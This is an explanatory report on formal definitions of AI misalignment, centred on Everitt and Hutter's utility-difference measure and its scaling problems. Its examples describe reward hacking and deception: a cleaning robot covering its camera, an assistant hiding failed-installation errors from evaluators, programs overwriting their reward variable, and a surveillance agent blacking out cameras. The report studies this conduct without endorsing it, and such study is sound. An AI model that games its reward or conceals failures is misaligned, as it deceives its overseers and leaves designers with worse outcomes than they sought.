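# Defining misalignment as the gap between an agent's utility function and its designer's

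## Reward, utility and policy

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act on the goals their designers or users have for them. A system that competently works toward some other goal is misaligned. To make this idea exact, researchers describe both the intended goal and the system's goal as utility functions, which assign a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Misalignment is then the gap between the utility function that expresses what the designer wants and the one that the system in effect optimises. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, expressed that gap as a single number, and other researchers have measured it in other ways. All of them draw on two older fields, reinforcement learning and decision theory.

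### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents it as a loop between an agent, which makes choices, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. One step later, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state.

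The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and on low battery it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Transition probabilities complete the model by giving the chance of each possible next state and reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so a state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

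A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, the robot might always search when its battery is high, and when its battery is low, wait half the time and recharge the other half. Comparing policies requires expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. Suppose that a search brings in two cans on average, and that a robot with a low battery has an 80% chance of finishing the search before the battery dies. The expected reward of searching on low battery is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1. Waiting gives a better immediate reward only if it yields more than one can on average.

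An action that pays well now can lead to a bad state later, so reinforcement learning scores policies by their total reward over time, called the return. For a task that ends, such as a game of chess, the return can be a plain sum. For a task that goes on without limit the plain sum could be infinite, and the usual remedy is to make later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The value of a policy is its expected return, and training adjusts the policy to raise that value.

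Real agents rarely have access to the full state of the world. A household robot, for example, must act on camera images and a record of its own movements. Models of such agents therefore replace the state with the history, which is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) define a policy as a mapping from the history so far to probabilities for the next action. Everitt and Hutter do the same, and let a utility function score whole histories, including infinite ones. Discounted total reward, which reinforcement learners usually optimise, is then one utility function among many. Another might assign 1 to every history in which no vase breaks and 0 to all others.

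In what they call the reward hypothesis, Sutton and Barto propose that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If so, the designer has to express everything they care about through one number per step, so the choice of that number matters a great deal. Sutton and Barto warn that designers should reward a chess program for winning, not for capturing pieces, because it might otherwise find ways to capture pieces while losing the game.

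### What a utility function measures

In decision theory, a utility function represents preferences an agent already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Any three numbers that rise from Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff record that order. To measure how far apart the options are, we can offer the traveller a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

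These distances matter when outcomes are uncertain, because two utility functions can rank every outcome the same way and still lead to different choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose the utility is 10 for staying dry without an umbrella, 5 for staying dry with one, and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

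In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem on when a utility function of this kind exists. It puts four conditions on preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: for any outcome that lies between a worse one and a better one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good.
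- Independence: mixing both sides of a comparison with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not reverse the comparison.

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, and only then, there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u.

The theorem allows many utility functions for the same preferences. If u fits an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b, for any positive number a and any number b, because scaling or shifting all the utilities equally does not change the ranking of expected utilities. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. In the holiday example, 4u + 1 gives 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff, which represents the same preferences as 0, 0.75 and 1.

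This freedom makes it hard to subtract one utility function from another. Subtracting the traveller's two sets of numbers gives differences of 1, 3.25 and 4. These should be zero, since both functions express the same preferences, but they reflect the choice of scale. The functions first need a common zero and a common unit, and preferences determine neither. Two people could agree about every possible lottery even if one loves Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Any rule for putting two utility functions on one scale is therefore a convention, and a measure of misalignment that subtracts them is arbitrary to the extent that the rule is.

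Adding a constant to the reward for each step can change which policy is best, unlike adding one to the utility of a whole history. Two exercises in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrate this. In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward raises the value of every state by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. In a task that ends, the policy can affect the number of steps. A robot that gets −1 for each step it spends in a maze does best by escaping quickly. Adding 2 to every reward gives it +1 for each step inside, so it does best by never leaving.

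### Three things called the objective

People use "the agent's objective" for what the designer wants, for the reward function used in training, and for whatever the trained policy pursues. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, separate similar levels with the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its place within a certain time with nothing broken. The design specification is the formula the designer builds in, which encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is what the robot turns out to do.

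In terms of utility, the designer's wishes are the true utility function, and the formula is a reward function. The formula is a proxy reward when it stands in for the true utility function without matching it. The agent's utility function is the one the trained policy in effect optimises. This function is close to Rudner and Toner's revealed specification, but behaviour and objective can differ. For example, a robot whose gripper slips will drop the mug even though breaking mugs is not its goal.

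A reward function can be learned instead of written by hand. Leike and colleagues proposed this because users often have only an implicit understanding of what they want. The user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, a separate model learns from that feedback what to reward, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on the model's output. Leike and colleagues point out that one can then ask separately whether the reward model is aligned and whether the policy is. Like a handwritten reward function, a learned one is only a means of getting the designer's wishes into the policy, and it can be wrong.

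Misalignment here means the gap between the true utility function and the agent's utility function. A faulty reward function can cause this gap, but it can also arise under a correct one, because a policy can learn a goal that merely correlated with high reward during training.

Papers differ in which two utility functions they compare. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a human principal the utility function u and an AI agent the utility function v, and works out when it still makes sense to delegate decisions to the agent. *ARCANE* (2025) describes a system where a manager passes on a stakeholder's preferences to worker agents, and defines a "utility gap" between the stakeholder's true utility and the proxy that the workers are given to optimise. The two approaches coincide only if the workers optimise the proxy they receive.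 *ARCANE* also counts a system as functionally aligned when its proxy ranks outputs in the same order as the true utility. That is enough for a worker that chooses its output directly, since the same output is best under both rankings. It is not enough when chance affects the result of a choice, because the best choice then also depends on how much better one result is than another.

The agent's utility function is usually implicit, and this causes most of the difficulty. Engineers can open a reward function and run it, whether it is a few lines of code or a trained model. A trained policy is typically a neural network, a very large set of numbers that turns observations into actions, and no part of it is a list of goals. Attributing a utility function to it means claiming that it chooses as if it were maximising that function, much as the traveller's choices fit a scale that the traveller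 never calculated. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives this claim a definite meaning, but only for agents that meet its four conditions. If a system prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, no assignment of numbers can represent its preferences, so it has no utility function to compare with the designer's.

Herrmann and colleagues concede that neural networks may have preferences that are circular or shift with the context, but they still model agents as expected-utility maximisers. They argue that this assumption supplies a benchmark for rational delegation, and that if broad delegation is hard to justify with a transparent, rational agent, it will be harder still with an opaque one. This is a fair defence of a result about how hard the problem is, but it does not help someone measure the gap in an actual network, which requires first finding the network's utility function, v.

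### The camera robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate several kinds of accident. If the robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none, cover messes with something it cannot see through, or hide from people who would tell it about new ones. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the objective as written without achieving the outcome the designer intended.

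In a simplified version with invented numbers, a camera checks the room for dirt, and the robot can take one of three actions.

| Action | True utility | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 1 | 1 |
| Cover the camera | −1 | 2 |

Covering the camera is worse for the designer than doing nothing, because the room stays dirty and the camera no longer shows it. It earns the highest proxy reward because a covered camera registers no dirt, while even a well-cleaned room has a speck left. Each episode consists of one action, so there are no later rewards to add or discount.

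The two columns are identical for doing nothing and for cleaning, so a designer who tested only those actions would see no fault in the proxy. They differ only in the last row, for covering the camera. A robot that optimises the proxy well will cover the camera, while a less capable robot that never discovers it can reach the camera will clean. A robot that cleans nine times out of ten and covers the camera the tenth time has an expected true utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and an expected proxy reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. A robot that always cleans gets 1 on both, so training on the proxy favours the robot that sometimes covers the camera.

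The table does not include the agent's utility function. If a trained robot covers the camera whenever it can, the proxy column is a reasonable guess at that function. But if the robot trained only in rooms where the camera was out of reach, and it cleans every time, its behaviour would fit the true utility column, the proxy column, and a function that scores only sweeping motions. To tell the true utility from the proxy, someone would have to put the robot in a room with a camera it can reach.

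## The difference measure of Everitt and Hutter

Suppose we know both the designer's and the agent's utility functions. Everitt and Hutter define misalignment as the average absolute difference between the two functions, over the histories that the agent's behaviour produces. The functions score different things and their units are arbitrary, so Everitt and Hutter first have to translate the designer's function into the agent's terms and put both on one scale.

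The definition dates from June 2018. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the weekly Alignment Newsletter, notes that it won first place in a round of the AI alignment prize. A year later, Everitt and Hutter replaced it with *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which uses diagrams of cause and effect to find where an agent has an incentive to interfere with its own reward. The newer paper does not quantify misalignment.

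### What each function scores

In Everitt and Hutter's model, the world passes through a sequence of states that the agent never sees directly. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which contains an observation and often a reward between 0 and 1. The true environment, written µ (mu), gives the probability of each next state and each percept.

The agent's utility function, U, assigns a number to each infinite history h of actions and percepts. The designer's utility function, D, assigns a number to each infinite sequence of states s. The inputs are deliberately different because the designer of a cleaning robot, for example, cares about the room, but the robot has only what its camera records.

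The agent also has a belief, written ξ (xi), which assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a list of hypotheses about the environment. It picks the policy with the highest expected U according to ξ. Since ξ can be wrong about µ, an agent can do badly by its own standards. Everitt and Hutter admit that practical agents are rarely perfect Bayesian reasoners, but they expect agents to come closer to this ideal as they become more intelligent.

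### The type cast

U takes a history and D takes a sequence of states, so the two cannot be subtracted as they stand. Everitt and Hutter convert the designer's function with what they call a type cast, a programmer's term for turning a value of one data type into another. The converted function, C, gives each history the average true utility of the state sequences that could lie behind it, weighted by how likely they are in the true environment:

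C(h) = E_µ[D(s) | h]

Suppose the robot has cleaned and its camera shows a spotless floor. In nine such cases out of ten the whole room is clean, which is worth 1 to the designer. In the tenth there is still dirt under the rug, which is worth 0. For this history, C is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A robot whose own utility function also gives 0.9 agrees with the designer as closely as possible given what the robot saw. If we instead compared the robot's 0.9 with the value of the room's actual state, the difference would be 0.1 in the clean cases and 0.9 in the others, for an average of 0.18 that is due to the robot's limited view rather than its goals.

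The cast allows only for uncertainty that remains given the history, which includes the robot's own actions. If the robot covered its camera and then registered no dirt, C is low, because it averages over the states that follow such an action, and in most of them the room is dirty. A utility function that scores only the camera image is high for the same history, and the difference counts as misalignment.

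Mistaken beliefs do not count as misalignment, because the probabilities in C come from µ and not from ξ. If a robot values a clean room exactly as its designer does but believes that covering the camera removes dirt, it will cover the camera. Its misalignment is still zero, because its utility function equals C on every history. The false belief instead reduces the utility the robot achieves by its own standards.

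This separation is clear in the formalism, where U and ξ are given separately, but Everitt and Hutter describe a case that blurs it. An aligned agent might never consider that its utility function could change, and so might not protect it. They call such an agent meta-misaligned and accept that it can be read either as incompetent at pursuing its goal or as revealing through its behaviour that it does not care whether the goal survives. They point out that decision theorists have long known that one agent can have several rational representations. Similarly, someone who only watches a robot cover its camera cannot tell whether it has the wrong goal or the wrong idea of what covering the camera does.

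The result depends heavily on whose probabilities go into the average. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare samples of a system's behaviour and training favours what they prefer. In their model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened and judges by the expected return given their own beliefs about the rest. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages of a failed installation. If the evaluator takes the absence of errors as a good sign, the assistant learns to hide failures because doing so earns a better rating than showing them. Lang and colleagues note that the evaluator's error would disappear if the evaluator knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the true environment. Everitt and Hutter's measure avoids the error because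 it uses the correct probabilities by definition, but only someone who knew µ could calculate it.

The Alignment Forum essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* similarly replaces a hidden quantity by its expected value, using the agent's own prior beliefs for the average. It does this for agents that care about things they never perceive, such as a donor whose money saves a life on another continent. The replacement leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged. It does change regret, the shortfall from a benchmark agent that knows the true environment from the start, because the benchmark agent then has to score rewards as if it lacked that knowledge. Everitt and Hutter's measure and main result use only expected utility, so the change in regret does not affect them.

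### Scaling and averaging

Both functions now score histories, but their units are still arbitrary. Everitt and Hutter shift each function and stretch it by a positive factor until its mean is 0 and its mean square is 1:

E_µ[U] = E_µ[C] = 0 and E_µ[U²] = E_µ[C²] = 1

Rescaling each utility function to have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, and therefore a standard deviation of 1, removes differences that are only a matter of notation. For example, the holiday traveller's two sets of utilities, 0, 0.75 and 1 or 1, 4 and 5, both become −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98 if the three cities are equally likely.

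Everitt and Hutter scale the designer's utility function after casting it, which has a side effect they do not mention. Suppose the designer cares only about whether a hidden pipe is leaking, with utility −1 if it is and 1 if it isn't. Both are equally likely, and the robot's only evidence is a sensor that is right 51% of the time. A good reading then has a cast utility of 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × (−1) = 0.02, and a bad one has −0.02. Scaling multiplies these by 50, to 1 and −1. The sensor reading now carries as much weight as a clear view of the pipe would have, and nothing in the scaled function shows that the robot can't observe most of what the designer cares about.

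With the functions on one scale, the definition is short. For an agent that starts with policy π,

misalignment = E_µ[ |U − C| given do(π₁ = π) ]

The "do" comes from the theory of causal graphs, where it distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. A burglar alarm is evidence of a burglar unless you set it off yourself. Here do(π₁ = π) means that we install policy π at the first step and do not intervene again. The policy may change later, for instance because the agent damages or rewrites part of itself, and the average includes whatever happens as a result. U stays as it was at the start. An aligned agent whose goals become corrupted on its second day therefore still has zero misalignment, although it performs badly by its original utility function.

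Shah worries that the guarantees from analyses like this depend on how one models the situation. If a person thinks better after a night's sleep, one could say that sleep changed the person's policy, or that the policy stayed the same and takes tiredness as an input. This choice doesn't affect the misalignment number, because both descriptions produce the same histories. It does matter for an agent that plans as if its policy could never change, another design that Everitt and Hutter consider.

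The definition averages over the agent's actual behaviour, which gives it an advantage over a comparison under fixed probabilities. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a fixed comparison can guarantee. In its example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The agent gives the first three the same values but gives the crash 1. The two utility functions disagree on only a quarter of the settings. With twenty switches and one such error, they would disagree on fewer than one in a million, but an agent that optimised its values well would still choose the crash.

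Cross and colleagues prove a general version for any finite set of states, none of which people consider perfect. If the permitted share of disagreement is large enough to allow even one wrong state, some function within the limit is catastrophic, meaning that ever stronger optimisation of it drives human value down to its minimum. Everitt and Hutter's average would reflect the crash, because an agent that always causes it spends all its time on the one setting where the functions differ. But calculating that average requires knowing what the agent will do. A pre-deployment test in a simulation where the crash setting is locked would give that setting no weight.

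### True value and µ-intelligence

Everitt and Hutter's Proposition 4 connects misalignment to how useful the agent is. It needs two more quantities. The true value of an agent is the expected true utility of running it:

true value = E_µ[D given do(π₁ = π)]

They call the other one µ-intelligence. It is the utility that the agent can expect by its own standards in the environment it is really in:

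µ-intelligence = E_µ[U given do(π₁ = π)]

µ-intelligence is so named to distinguish it from Legg-Hutter intelligence, which measures how well an agent would do in an unknown environment. A robot that comes with a floor plan of its office will typically have higher µ-intelligence in that office, but no higher Legg-Hutter intelligence. Both µ-intelligence and true value are scaled so that the average is 0, so a negative true value means a result worse than that average, not necessarily harm.

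Proposition 4 states that

true value ≥ µ-intelligence − misalignment

The proof has three steps. First, the expected value of C equals the true value. For each history, C is the average of D over the states behind that history, so by the law of total expectation, averaging C over all histories gives the overall average of D.

Next, write the true value as µ-intelligence minus the difference between the two:

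E[C] = E[U] − (E[U] − E[C]) ≥ E[U] − |E[U] − E[C]|

The inequality holds because no number is larger than its absolute value.

Finally, the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. For example, differences of 2 and −2 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 2. So |E[U] − E[C]| is at most E|U − C|, which is the misalignment. Replacing |E[U] − E[C]| with the misalignment can only lower the right-hand side, which gives the proposition.

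The law of total expectation requires that the average inside C and the average outside it refer to the same process. This causes no difficulty if the policy responds only to the history, because the history includes the actions and the policy then gives no further information about the hidden states. But if states can alter the policy directly, as Everitt and Hutter allow, a change in the agent's behaviour may be evidence of a hidden state, and the strength of that evidence depends on the agent's starting policy. The proof then holds only if the cast is calculated for that starting policy. The definition of the cast does not mention a policy, although the proof inserts one.

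The true value can exceed the bound. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a misaligned, unintelligent agent that still does useful things. In 2018 they thought this described most AI systems, because their reward functions would be poor guides if optimised to the extreme, but the systems had limited intelligence and physical restrictions on what they could do.

The proof also gives the exact gap between the true value and the bound, which is E[(C − U) + |C − U|]. The two terms cancel where C is below U and add up to twice the difference where C is above U. So the gap is twice the average amount by which the designer's utility exceeds the agent's, with histories where it doesn't counted as zero. The bound is exact for an agent that never ends up in histories its designer values more than the agent does, and loose otherwise.

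The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the true value is at most µ-intelligence plus misalignment. Misalignment therefore limits how far the true value can be from µ-intelligence in either direction. Everitt and Hutter expect that for highly intelligent agents the true value will probably fall rapidly as misalignment grows. They may well be right, but this does not follow from Proposition 4, which gives only a lower bound that the agent's true value could far exceed.

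A stronger assumption about the error gives a stronger guarantee. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) assumes that the agent's utility at each step lies between 0 and 1 and differs from the human one by at most ε, whatever the history. With discount rate γ, the agent's total score for any policy is then within ε/(1 − γ) of the human score. In the worst case, the agent overrates the policy it chooses and underrates the best policy, each by that amount, so people lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the loss is at most 1 out of a possible 10.

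Everitt and Hutter's measure cannot give a guarantee of this kind by itself, because it averages over what the agent does and leaves out how the agent scores the better policy it passed over. But it does not require the two utility functions to be close everywhere. Tětek and colleagues avoid the problem of units by assuming that both functions are already on a common scale.

Everitt and Hutter also separate wrong utilities from wrong beliefs, and calculate how much loss each can cause. With the same γ, a bound of 0.05 on the error in the agent's beliefs allows a loss of about 6.2 out of 10. The two losses are hard to compare, because an error of 0.05 in a probability and an error of 0.05 in a utility are not mistakes of the same size. Still, the result shows how much loss a measure can leave out when it excludes wrong beliefs.

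Neither loss increases if the agent can rewrite itself, provided that it always chooses the action it judges best. An agent whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε may rewrite itself into one with different goals, and the possible loss then grows exponentially with time. At ε = 0.05, the loss could reach its maximum of 10 after about 50 steps.

### The camera robot on a common scale

The office robot from the previous section can do nothing, clean, or cover its camera. The true utilities of these actions are 0, 1 and −1, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. We take the proxy as the robot's utility function and assume that each action determines the whole history, so that the cast changes nothing. Scaling the functions requires probabilities for the three actions, and we use equal ones for simplicity.

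The true utilities have a mean of 0 and a mean square of (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. Dividing them by √(2/3) ≈ 0.816 gives 0, 1.22 and −1.22. The proxy has a mean of 1. Subtracting this mean leaves −1, 0 and 1, and dividing by 0.816 gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The quantities in Proposition 4 are then as follows for a robot that always takes the same action.

| Action | True value | µ-intelligence | Misalignment | µ-intelligence − misalignment |
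|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −1.22 | 1.22 | −2.45 |
| Clean | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| Cover the camera | −1.22 | 1.22 | 2.45 | −1.22 |

The bound is exact for covering, where the robot achieves the highest utility it can by its own utility function and the designer gets the worst of the three outcomes. For cleaning, the bound is 2.45 too low, because it allows for the worst outcome when the designer gets the best one.

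Switching from cleaning to covering the camera raises a robot's µ-intelligence and its misalignment by 1.22 each. The two changes cancel, so the bound stays at −1.22 while the true value falls by 2.45. The bound is also −1.22 for a robot that cleans nine times out of ten and covers the camera the tenth time, although its true value is 0.98, almost the maximum. With this proxy, the bound in Proposition 4 therefore doesn't distinguish good robots from bad ones.

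The measure does better with a less faulty proxy. If covering the camera earned 0.5 instead of 2, the scaled proxy would be −1.22 for doing nothing, 1.22 for cleaning and 0 for covering. A robot that optimised this proxy would clean, so its misalignment would be 0 and the bound would be 1.22, which is the true value. The proxy would still wrongly rank covering the camera above doing nothing, but this would matter only if the robot couldn't clean, for example because it had run out of cleaning fluid.

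The table also shows that misalignment depends on more than the two utility functions. The functions are the same in every row, but the robot that covers the camera is twice as misaligned as the one that cleans. This is misleading for a designer who wants to know how dangerous the robot's goals are, because the robot gets the lower number until it discovers that it can reach the camera, and then the number doubles.

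### Which policy sets the scale

The objections that follow are original to this report. First, the scaling formula contains E_µ[U], an average over histories, which depend on what the agent does, but the formula does not specify a policy. In Everitt and Hutter's causal graph of an agent that is part of its environment, the starting policy is a node without causes, and they give no probabilities for it. The average is therefore undefined until someone chooses a policy, or probabilities for the policies. The equal odds for the camera robot were such a choice.

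Proposition 4 becomes trivial if the scaling uses the policy being judged, which is an obvious candidate because the misalignment formula uses it too. The agent's and the designer's average utilities under this policy are then both set to 0. These averages are the µ-intelligence and the true value, respectively, so the proposition reduces to the claim that 0 is at least 0 minus a non-negative number, which holds for every agent.

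Actions that the robot never takes would also have no effect on the measure. Suppose a robot does nothing half the time and cleans the other half. The true utilities of those two actions are 0 and 1, and so are the proxy rewards, so the two are identical after scaling and the misalignment is 0. It would still be 0 if the proxy gave a thousand points for covering the camera, because the robot never does that.

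The results are stranger for a robot that only cleans or covers the camera. True utility and proxy reward are exact opposites after scaling, and if the robot covers the camera with probability p, its misalignment is 4√(p(1 − p)). This rises from 1.2 at p = 0.1 to a maximum of 2 at p = 0.5, then falls. A robot that covers the camera 99 times out of 100 has a misalignment of 0.40, the same as one that covers it once in 100 times and much lower than one that covers it once in ten.

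Under this reading, misalignment is undefined for a robot that always covers the camera, because neither function varies over the one thing the robot does, and scaling would mean dividing by zero. The philosophical article *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* faces the same problem when it puts rival moral theories on a common scale. It leaves a theory's numbers unchanged if the theory ranks all options equally, on the grounds that the scale of an indifferent theory does not matter. That reasoning does not apply to the robot, whose utility function is constant over what the robot does but far from indifferent overall. If we shifted both means to 0 without stretching, the robot would count as perfectly aligned.

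The alternative is to scale under the same fixed reference distribution for every policy. Proposition 4 is then no longer trivial, but the answers depend on the distribution. Here is the same camera robot under three such distributions.

| Odds of doing nothing, cleaning and covering | Misalignment of cleaning | Misalignment of covering |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.46 | 4.13 |
| Equal | 1.22 | 2.45 |
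| 10%, 10%, 80% | 3.75 | 0.94 |

In the last row, the robot that cleans is four times as misaligned as the robot that covers its camera, although neither the robots nor the designer has changed. This happens because scaling puts the zero of each utility function at its average under the reference distribution. If covering dominates that distribution, both functions are close to zero for covering, and so close to each other. More generally, the functions tend to look similar on whatever outcomes the reference distribution makes likely.

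Some principle might pick the distribution, and *Statistical normalization methods* looks for one in its own field. It distinguishes narrow methods, which set a new scale for every decision, from broad methods, which set one scale for all the decisions a person might face. It rejects narrow methods, partly because they can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A, and partly because they cannot represent one decision as having higher stakes than another. Scaling under the policy being judged resembles a narrow method and has a similar defect. It gives each policy its own units, so the numbers for two policies are not comparable.

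For the broad kind, the article proposes weighting options by the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence. An AI system and its designer may have different priors, so someone would still have to choose which prior to use.

The article tentatively concludes that equalising variance, as Everitt and Hutter do, is the best of the statistical methods because it gives each theory an equal say when someone is unsure which is right. That aim makes sense for a compromise between moral theories, but misalignment is not a compromise between the robot and its designer, and no one wants the robot's proxy to have an equal say. Another essay on the problem, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, describes its author's work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill on a principled way to scale each utility function separately, and says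 that in a certain sense the work failed.

One could also fix the ends of the scale instead of using a distribution, as Cross and colleagues do in their railway example, where 0 is the worst outcome imaginable and 1 the best. But then outcomes that never happen affect the result. Suppose the office robot's designer can imagine a fire, with a utility of −9, while the best outcome remains a clean room at 1. The true utilities of doing nothing, cleaning and covering become 0.9, 1 and 0.8. If the proxy's range is still 0 to 2, the proxy utilities become 0, 0.5 and 1. The difference is now 0.5 for cleaning and only 0.2 for covering.

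Some conclusions do not depend on the choice of scale. If the robot's utility function is a positive rescaling of the designer's, misalignment is 0 under every reference distribution that lets the functions vary. For a fixed distribution, one can also compare the robot's policies and learn which of them lead to outcomes that the two functions score very differently. But a misalignment of 1.2 means little unless the distribution is also reported. The most useful distribution would probably cover the actions that the agent could take once it became more capable, because a designer most needs to know about those, but they are also the hardest to list in advance.

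### Differences without conflict

Even with an agreed scale, two utility functions can differ greatly while an agent would make the same choices under either. Suppose an agent can bet on a fair coin. If it bets, heads has utility 1 for the agent and 0 for the designer, and tails has the reverse. If it declines, both get 0.

If the reference distribution comes from a policy that bets half the time, each utility function is 1 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.433. After scaling, a payoff of 1 becomes 1.73 and a payoff of 0 becomes −0.58. Whichever side the coin lands on, one party gets 1.73 and the other −0.58, so the misalignment of betting is 2.31, nearly as high as for the robot that covers its camera.

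Yet the agent and the designer rank all policies the same way. A policy that bets with probability q has an expected payoff of q/2 for each of them, so both want the agent to bet every time. The true value of betting is 0.58, equal to its µ-intelligence, but Proposition 4 guarantees only 0.58 − 2.31 = −1.73, which is lower than any outcome the designer could get. Declining has a misalignment of 0, since both parties get nothing, and a true value of −0.58. Someone who chose the agent with the lower misalignment would pick the one that never bets and leave the designer worse off.

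The cause is the last step of the proof, where the absolute value moves inside the average. The agent's utility is 2.31 above the designer's on heads and 2.31 below it on tails. These differences cancel in the expected payoffs, which determine what each party wants the agent to do, but they add up in the misalignment. Taking the absolute value after averaging would give 0 for the bet. It would also make the measure equal to the distance between µ-intelligence and true value, so Proposition 4 would be true by definition.

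The definition can reasonably be defended on the ground that the parties disagree about how the coin should land, and a choice between coins would reveal this. If the agent can choose between a fair coin and one that lands heads 80% of the time, it will pick the weighted coin, and the designer's expected payoff will drop from 0.5 to 0.2. Weighting the coin without offering this choice is not enough, because betting is then worth 0.8 to the agent and 0.2 to the designer, and both still prefer it to declining. It would be enough if the loser's payoff were −1 instead of 0, because the bet would then be worth 0.6 to the agent and −0.6 to the designer.

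The 2.31 reflects a conflict that would matter if the agent had more options or faced different odds. Measures based only on how the two parties rank policies would show no conflict over the fair coin, and would give no warning of what happens when the agent can choose the coin. A designer who expects the agent to gain such influence has reason to prefer the difference measure. But Everitt and Hutter define misalignment for a particular environment µ, and the agent and the designer have nothing to disagree about in the environment with one fair coin. To use the number as a warning about other environments, one would have to specify them and calculate it for each.

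## Where the two utility functions come apart in reinforcement learning

A measure of misalignment can show that an agent's utility function differs from its designer's, but it can't explain why. Everitt and Hutter spend most of their 2018 paper on the reasons, tracing the steps by which a designer's wishes should come to guide a reinforcement learner and looking for where something can go wrong.

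### The causal-graph method

The method begins with a causal graph, a diagram in which each node is a part of the system and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The office-cleaning robot's action changes the room, the state of the room determines the camera image, and the reward function turns the image into a number, which the robot receives as its reward signal. The designer intends the robot to earn reward by this route. But the graph also needs an arrow for every other effect the robot's actions could have. If the robot can reach its camera, an arrow runs from its action straight to the image, and if it can edit its own software, another runs to the reward function.

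For each node, Everitt and Hutter then ask whether it could be wrong from the start, and whether the agent's actions or other events could alter it. A function is wrong from the start if it contains a mistake or if some inputs make it produce the wrong output, and a signal is wrong if it is inaccurate. The table shows some of their examples for an agent with a fixed reward function. Of these, only the *Road Runner* case actually happened.

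| Node | Wrong from the start | Altered by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | In the video game *Road Runner*, an agent let itself be killed at the end of the first level to avoid the harder second one | An agent that receives wireless updates designs one that makes every reward the maximum |
| Reward signal | Wrong whenever the reward function is | A program overwrites the variable that stores its reward |
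| Observation | A robot vacuum cleaner points its sensors at the clean parts of the room | A surveillance agent that earns reward for low crime blacks out its cameras |

In Everitt and Hutter's view, each such shortcut removes almost all of the agent's incentive to do what the designer wants, so no source of misalignment is much more benign than the others. This is a judgement about examples they chose, and they do not calculate their measure of misalignment for any of them.

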